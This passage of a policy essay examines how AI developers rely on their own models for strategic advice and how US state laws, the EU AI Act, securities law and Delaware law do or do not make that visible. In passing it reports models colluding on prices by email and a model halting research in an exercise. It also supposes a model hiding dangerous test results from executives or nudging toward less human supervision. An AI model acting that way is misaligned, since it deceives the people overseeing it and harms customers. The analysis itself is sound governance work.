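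But chief executives have always approved things they can't assess. Few could check a chip design or a tax opinion, so they rely on specialists and consultants. Liberty says that half the time companies hire consultants as cover for decisions they have already made, and that AI can provide that cover faster and more cheaply.

The comparison with consultants is apt in some respects. A model may even be easier to understand, since an executive can keep asking it for explanations without embarrassment or extra fees. But a company can judge a tax adviser by 20 years of work, while it may replace a model after a few months. It can also sue a negligent adviser, whereas an AI developer that follows bad advice from its own model has no one else to hold responsible.

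A tax adviser's mistakes are mostly about tax, but a model used by the finance, legal and research departments can make the same mistake in all three. The department that should catch an error may therefore make it too. Comparing a model to a human adviser is most convincing at a company that still employs people who could have written the model's plan themselves.

### When competitors get the same advice

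Suppose five AI developers must each choose between building a larger version of their current model and trying a new approach. Each has a 70% chance of choosing the larger model. If they decide independently, all five will choose it about 17% of the time. If they all follow the same AI adviser, which has a 70% chance of recommending the larger model, all five will choose it 70% of the time.

There is now a much greater chance that nobody is working on the alternative, even though no single company has become more likely to be wrong. If a whole industry followed an adviser that behaved as GPT-5 did in the battery exercise, where it stopped research on the new technology, the industry could end up without a replacement for its old products.

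Prices could converge too. In the vending-machine competition, models fixed prices by emailing each other, but similar models might not need to communicate. If each company's model predicts that competitors would immediately match a price cut, each will probably advise against one. Customers would pay more, even though there would be no illegal agreement for a regulator to find.

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment gives this argument limited support. Talking to the chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. But the participants were individuals using one chatbot, not competing companies. Some of the convergence was presumably an improvement, since people who correct their mistakes tend to reach the same answer.

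Companies also give their models different data and goals, and the battery exercise showed that even a small change in the instructions can alter the advice a lot. Liberty argues that companies can use the same tool differently, in answer to Warren Buffett's observation that when every textile mill buys the same better loom, the gains go to customers. And consultants and business schools have been giving competitors similar ideas for decades.

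AI developers are probably less exposed to this risk than their customers, because many of them can consult their own models. This risk also makes the first one less likely, because a company can't easily use advice to pull ahead if its competitors' advice is equally good.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more general reason for doubt. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, much as electricity did, and regard it as a tool that people can keep under control. They argue that people can limit an AI system's power to change the world even as it becomes more capable.

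On this view, good advice doesn't give a company much power, because advice is easy to get and the company still needs chips, staff, customers and permits to carry it out. Liberty similarly argues that companies usually know what they ought to do but have trouble doing it. A cleverer plan might not have won over Meta's staff when they revolted against Zuckerberg's reorganisation.

People also don't simply do what a model recommends. Ozturk Birim and colleagues cite studies in which managers gave advice from algorithms 25% to 30% of the weight in their final decisions. An AI company would have to rely on its model's advice much more than that before the model was effectively in charge.

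Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. AI systems have since probably matched the best human forecasters, which doesn't refute the prediction but makes it less likely to be right.

Their account is more reassuring about AI taking power for itself than about people misusing or misjudging AI's advice. Krafton's chief executive had full authority over his decisions and still followed much of a plan that ended badly in court. The scenario with one executive and a few researchers could happen with people still in charge, if too few of them held authority. AI companies may also be an exception to the slow spread of AI, since they use new models before anyone else can.

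### Which risks depend on an unreleased model

Only the argument about a private lead assumes that a company has a model others can't use. If the best model were public, a competitor could buy the same advice on the same day, though a company could still gain an advantage by using the model more skilfully or running more copies.

Biased advice and loss of understanding are possible with any model, including the public ChatGPT, but both are harder to correct when the model is private. Millions of customers might notice that a public model flatters them, and outside researchers can test it. An unreleased model has far fewer users, who all work for the same company and may share the same assumptions. If a public model gives different advice, executives may assume it is wrong because it is the weaker model. Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged to Mills that the company's responsibility covers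 "how we use models ourselves, not only what we release".

Convergence mostly depends on competitors using the same or similar models, so it is more likely when they use public ones. A company that consults a model nobody else has is less likely to copy its competitors' mistakes, but that exclusive advice could also give it an advantage over them.

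## Rules and proposals that would make internal use visible

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all have laws that cover at least some internal use of AI. Legislators wrote them mainly to prevent disasters, so a company can probably comply with all four without revealing whether a model helped choose its strategy. Company law is more relevant because it deals with how directors make decisions, but it was not written with AI advisers in mind.

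### California's SB 53

The oldest of the three state laws is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its main duties apply to companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

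Each of these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments as part of the "decision to deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally", and it must cover risk "resulting from the internal use of its frontier models".

SB 53 addresses one strategic decision, whether to release a model. But if executives based that decision on the unreleased model's summary of its own safety tests, nothing in these clauses would specifically require the framework to mention it.

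The public learns less about unreleased models than about released ones. A company must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, but "deploy" means making the model available to a third party. So by 24 November, OpenAI had used its mathematics model for 12 weeks without being required to publish a report on it.

The state gets somewhat more information. The company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of "catastrophic risk resulting from internal ...", either every three months or on "another reasonable schedule specified by the large frontier developer". The office must restrict access to staff who need to know, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests.

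The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Bad advice about prices or data centres does not qualify. The law excludes "loss of value of equity" from property damage, so if a model recommended an acquisition that wiped $100 billion off a company's market value, the company would not have to report it.

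Deceptive advice is a possible exception. A company must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, including a model using "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must materially increase catastrophic risk. A model that hid dangerous test results from executives so that they would release it might qualify. A model that slightly favoured experiments reducing human supervision would be a harder case, because the company would have to notice the pattern and then conclude that it was deception.

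SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They can report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues, but SB 53 doesn't protect them if they tell a journalist. An analyst who knows that the finance chief follows a model's budget advice is unlikely to be a covered employee, and probably hasn't seen a danger or a violation. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations.

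### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), uses much of California's wording on internal use but gives the state more control over the information.

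In New York, a company that wants to send its summaries less often than every three months needs a schedule "agreed upon by the office", a new unit in the Department of Financial Services. The office can pass the summaries to other government bodies, whereas California's equivalent clause mentions only incident reports and reports from employees. New York also requires large developers to file a statement with their addresses, main owners and contacts, but the statement doesn't have to list the models they use internally.

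New York's office can add reporting requirements that "facilitate safety and transparency" without a new statute. It might be able to require a company to record any AI advice on whether a model is safe to release. A rule about AI advice on advertising budgets would be much harder to connect to the Act's purpose. The Act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and it has no whistleblower protections of its own.

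Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such audits. The Illinois act also requires a disclosure statement like New York's. Carahsoft, a government technology supplier, lists the filing date as 1 January 2027.

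The bill the Illinois Senate passed gives the auditor "access to all materials reasonably necessary". The enacted law gives the same access, including to unredacted versions of published documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The auditor and the company can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the audit's result, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

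An auditor with this access could see a lot of evidence about decisions, but would be checking whether the company followed its own framework. Suppose the framework requires three officials to review test results before each release. The auditor would read the minutes to confirm that they did, and might discover that they had read only the model's summary. But the auditor would have no specific duty to find out whether the model had also recommended the release date.

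The Senate's version also lets the company restrict copying and note-taking, and redact trade secrets from the report it publishes, so an auditor might learn something about the company's use of AI advice that the public doesn't see.

California's SB 53 already required large developers to offer whistleblowers an anonymous internal channel, update the employee monthly and inform directors quarterly. Illinois's law imposes the same three requirements in almost the same words, although Davis Wright Tremaine cites them as the reason Illinois's whistleblower rules are stronger. The audit is the more important difference between the two laws.

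None of the fines is large for a frontier developer. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and the other two states' bills allow up to $3 million for repeated violations. Anthropic, for example, has committed to about $450 billion of cloud agreements, and a company spending on that scale would probably worry more about bad publicity than about the fines.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. As Kwon and Casper explain, the Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service in the EU, which includes supplying it "for own use". The Act exempts systems that exist "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", but they argue that this exemption shouldn't cover AI that speeds up the development of commercial models.

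The Act treats models separately from the systems built around them. Its duties for models depend on a company placing the model on the market, and giving it to the company's own staff doesn't clearly count. According to Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model "should be considered to be placed on the market" if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service.

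The same recital also says that the duties for models should not apply to a company's own model when the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. Some strategic advice seems to fit this exclusion, such as a chief executive's private conversation with the model about which of two projects to fund. An agent that helps build the next commercial model probably doesn't fit, because its work is essential to a product. A model that helps choose whom to lay off probably doesn't either, because that affects people's rights.

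This exclusion would make little difference for a model the company already sells in Europe, because that model is already on the market. But an unreleased model that executives use only for advice could fall outside the rules. The exclusion is in a recital, which guides interpretation of the law but doesn't create a separate rule, so a court could read it narrowly. The Act may not apply at all to an executive who consults the model in San Francisco.

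The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, explains in more detail how companies can meet their duties for models. Signatories agree to assess systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including before release. Regulators receive a detailed report when a model goes on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, Kwon and Casper find that regulators mainly get a high-level description of the company's procedures and reports of any serious incidents.

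### Testing the three gaps

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in these laws: unclear scope, checks that can't keep up with changing systems, and regulators' dependence on what companies tell them. They published in January 2026, before Illinois passed its law and before the recent series of unreleased models.

They object that neither California nor New York defines "extensive" internal use. Illinois has since copied the word without defining it. Ten executives asking a model one question a day would use it very little, but that use could have enormous influence, and the statutes don't make clear whether it counts as extensive.

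But the word "extensively" matters less than Kwon and Casper suggest. In all three states' texts, it appears only in the clause about reviewing risk assessments before a decision. The duties to manage risk from internal use and to send the state summaries of any assessments apply whether or not the use is extensive. The narrow definition of catastrophic risk excludes far more strategic advice than the vagueness of "extensively" does.

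Recent models support their second objection. Suppose OpenAI sends California summaries on 1 July and 1 October. Its staff were using Astra by 1 August, and the first customers had it on 3 September. The first summary covering internal use of Astra could then reach the state four weeks after the launch. Quarterly reports would work better for the mathematics model, which stayed inside the company much longer.

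Event-based reporting could be faster, but someone has to decide which events count. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then changes slightly every day in February. By March the system might be much more capable, though the company could honestly have judged each change too small to report. When a company uses a model to help make decisions, an important change might be as simple as giving the model access to the board's files.

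The third gap is that California and New York receive summaries but have no routine way to compare them with the underlying evidence. This gap will narrow in 2028, when Illinois's auditors will be able to check whether a company followed its own procedures. The auditors still won't have to report on AI advice unless it is relevant to catastrophic risk.

A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. But its enforcement depends on a company releasing a model "outside the custody of the developer", so it would have little force over a model the company never releases. The weights also wouldn't show what an executive had asked the model or how the executive used the answer.

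One remedy Kwon and Casper discuss would fit strategic advice much better. They suggest basing duties on what a system does, including whether it performs "consequential work the organization relies on". That could cover a hundred-word answer that decides whether a merger goes ahead, but regulators would have to trust the company's description of the system's work. A limit based on computing power would be easier to verify, but it would miss the merger advice almost entirely because such a short answer takes so little computing power to produce.

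### What listed companies must tell investors

Anthropic now has to file regular reports for investors, as Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company have done for years. US securities rules require these companies to describe the material risks to their business, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. The rules don't specifically require companies to disclose whether their managers take advice from AI.

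Whether such advice is material depends on how much the company stakes on it. Investors don't need to know that a finance chief used Claude to check a travel budget, but if the company signs $100 billion of contracts because of a forecast that only Claude can explain, that reliance could well be a material risk. Anthropic's prospectus warns of flaws passing from one model to the next, but that warning concerns research and doesn't imply that Anthropic must describe how its executives choose contracts.

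Companies can often stay silent about how they use AI internally. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors can't use the main antifraud rule to sue over pure silence. Under that rule, they can sue over an omission only if it makes something the company said misleading. For example, investors might have a case if an annual report states that "experienced managers independently forecast our computing needs" when the managers simply accept the model's forecast. They probably don't if the report doesn't mention how the company makes its forecasts. The rules for a prospectus are stricter, because investors can also sue when a company leaves out a material fact that the rules required.

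Companies take a bigger risk by exaggerating their use of AI than by not disclosing it. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced that two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, would pay $400,000 in total to settle charges that they had overstated their use of AI. An AI company that told investors its model ran the business would need to be able to prove it.

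In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies disclose how their boards oversee AI and, where material, how AI affects their internal operations. This could reveal some information about executives' use of AI, though "operations" might mean only customer service and coding. The committee advises the SEC and can't make rules.

### Can directors rely on a model's advice?

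Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on other people's advice. Section 141(e) of the state's General Corporation Law covers information from the company's officers, employees and board committees. It also covers information from any other person the company has "selected with reasonable care", on matters the director reasonably believes are within that person's "professional or expert competence".

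A model isn't an officer, an employee or, in the ordinary sense, a person, so a board that followed Claude's advice on whether to buy a company probably couldn't claim the protection it would get for following an investment bank's. The section also protects reliance on "the records of the corporation", and a lawyer might argue that a saved AI report counts as one. That argument seems weak, because the section treats outside expertise separately and attaches conditions to it.

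The answer changes if a human presents the advice. Suppose the finance chief asks Claude for a recommendation, checks it and gives the board a report under her own name. The directors are then relying on an officer, and the law generally protects them if they do so in good faith. That protection makes sense because someone accountable has reviewed the advice. But it also gives a company a reason to pass every AI recommendation through a person, and the minutes may then record only that person's name.

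A board must still think for itself when a person relays an AI model's advice to it. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), directors had approved the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, relying largely on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the law protects "good faith, not blind, reliance". Directors who approved a plan because the company's model was known to be brilliant, without understanding the plan or questioning anyone who did, would be in a weak position.

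Losing the protection doesn't by itself make directors liable. Delaware courts rarely second-guess business decisions, and many companies' charters spare directors from paying damages for mere carelessness. So the rule gives directors a modest incentive to have a human check the advice, and doesn't require anyone to tell the public.

Stockholders can sometimes inspect a company's records if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. Since a 2025 amendment, they can usually get only formal documents, including board minutes and materials given to directors. A stockholder might therefore obtain a model's recommendation if it is in the board papers, but will usually need a lawsuit to get one from the chief executive's chat history, as in the Krafton case.

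### The voluntary promises of September 2026

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic promised in September could see more than a stockholder or a state agency. They are to have about the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. But those teams may not see the chief executive's chats or the papers behind a pricing decision. If they don't, equal access won't help an evaluator find out whether Claude influenced the chief executive or the pricing decision.

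Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Six weeks later, Anthropic's prospectus still described using the evaluators as a future plan, on Mowshowitz's reading. METR's assessment at Anthropic doesn't show that the company has kept the promise, because METR had already started that work in August. Wider access is feasible, since four companies gave outside assessors access to internal information for a METR study in 2026.

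On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Directors could use the committee to ask which major decisions a model had influenced. But the accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Outsiders would also learn little if the company kept the committee's answers private.

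### Keeping a record of the advice

In a 2025 Apollo Research paper, Stix and colleagues recommended that companies extend their safety frameworks to internal deployment, write policies on who may use an internal system and for what, set up internal bodies to oversee that use, and share selected information with governments.

A usage policy could cover strategic decisions by treating them as a separate purpose. For example, a company might let any employee ask an unreleased model to fix code but require approval before anyone asked it whether to release its successor. The approval would leave a record that the model was used, but the record wouldn't show whether the model's answer changed the decision.

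To show whether a model's advice affected a decision, a company would need a record of the decision itself. Before consulting the model, the executives would write down their options and which one they preferred. They would then record the model's name and version, the question they asked, the model's recommendation, and their final choice. If they preferred one option before asking and chose another afterwards, an assessor would have good evidence that the advice mattered, though the executives might have changed their minds for another reason.

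The rule would take little staff time if it covered only major decisions. If a company made 40 such decisions a year and each record took three hours, the total would be 120 hours, less than a tenth of one employee's working year. Recording every tactical choice by research agents this way would be impractical, since Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August. Automatic logs and samples would work better for those.

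Trade secrets are a more serious objection. A model's advice on next year's products is about as sensitive as the plan itself, and a leak could help every competitor. Anthropic redacted key evidence from METR's report on research speed, so it would presumably object even more strongly to publishing product advice. Kwon and Casper point out that banking, nuclear and drug regulators already handle confidential information, and that American nuclear inspectors work on site.

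An assessor could read the records on the company's premises and publish only totals. In an invented example, the public might learn that executives consulted a model in 22 of 40 major decisions, changed their stated preference in five, and used an unreleased model in three of those five. Outsiders would learn most of what they want to know from such totals, and the company would not have to reveal its product plans.

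The hardest problem is that executives can keep a model's advice off the record. A chief executive could ask a model a question at home and present the answer at work as a personal view. Someone could describe a recommendation as "background research", or write down their preferred option after seeing the model's answer. Lawyers might encourage this, because a record that helps an assessor could also help someone suing the company.

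A rule could make evasion riskier by requiring a signed statement for every major decision, whether or not anyone used AI. For example, the executive responsible for each model release or contract above $1 billion would have to state whether anyone had consulted an AI system, and sign the answer. If the duty applied only when someone used AI, a missing record would be easy to overlook. With a statement required every time, an executive hiding AI use would have to sign a "no" that a log, a colleague or a court could later contradict. Kwon and Casper mention personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent how their companies use internal systems, which would give them more reason to answer truthfully.

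Unreleased models may be the easiest to monitor in this way. A chief executive can open a public chatbot on a private phone, but normally has to reach an unreleased model through systems the company controls. The company can automatically log the time and content of each request, and an assessor can check whether the stated preference came before the request. Someone with enough authority could still turn off logging or delete the logs, so an outsider or an independent team would need to keep a copy.

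Keeping such records could also lead some executives to stop asking for advice that would have improved their decisions, and others to fill in the form without much thought. Limiting the rule to a few dozen decisions and keeping the contents confidential would reduce both problems. The rule would still miss AI's influence over what information executives retrieve and read, because few of them would think of a summary as advice.

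The table compares the existing rules, the voluntary promises and the proposals.

| Measure | Does it cover internal use? | Does it cover decision-making? | Who sees the information? | Since when? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, for catastrophic risk | Only how the company reviews risk before release or extensive internal use | The public sees the framework; a state office sees confidential summaries | 1 January 2026 |
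| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, for catastrophic risk | Same as California | The public sees the framework; a state office sees summaries and can share them within government | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, for catastrophic risk | Same as California, with an auditor checking compliance | The auditor sees internal files; the public sees a redacted report | Disclosure statement from 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
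| EU AI Act and code of practice | Often, but perhaps not "purely internal processes" | Only where relevant to the risks it regulates | Mainly regulators | 2 August 2025 for general-purpose models |
| US securities law | Only if material to investors | Only if reliance on AI is material, or silence makes a statement misleading | Investors and the public | Already applies to listed companies, now including Anthropic |
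| Delaware company law | No specific rule | Yes, through directors' duties, but with no duty to disclose AI advice | Directors; sometimes stockholders or a court | Already applies |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes | Not clearly | The evaluators, and the public if they can publish | Promised in September 2026 |
| White House accord | Possibly, through internal controls | Possibly, through a board committee | The auditor and directors; public access unclear | Signed 29 September 2026 |
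| Apollo's recommendations | Yes | Only if usage policies include it | Internal overseers and selected government bodies | Proposed in 2025 |
| Decision records | Yes | Yes, for major decisions | An assessor, with totals for the public | Not required by any of the laws above |
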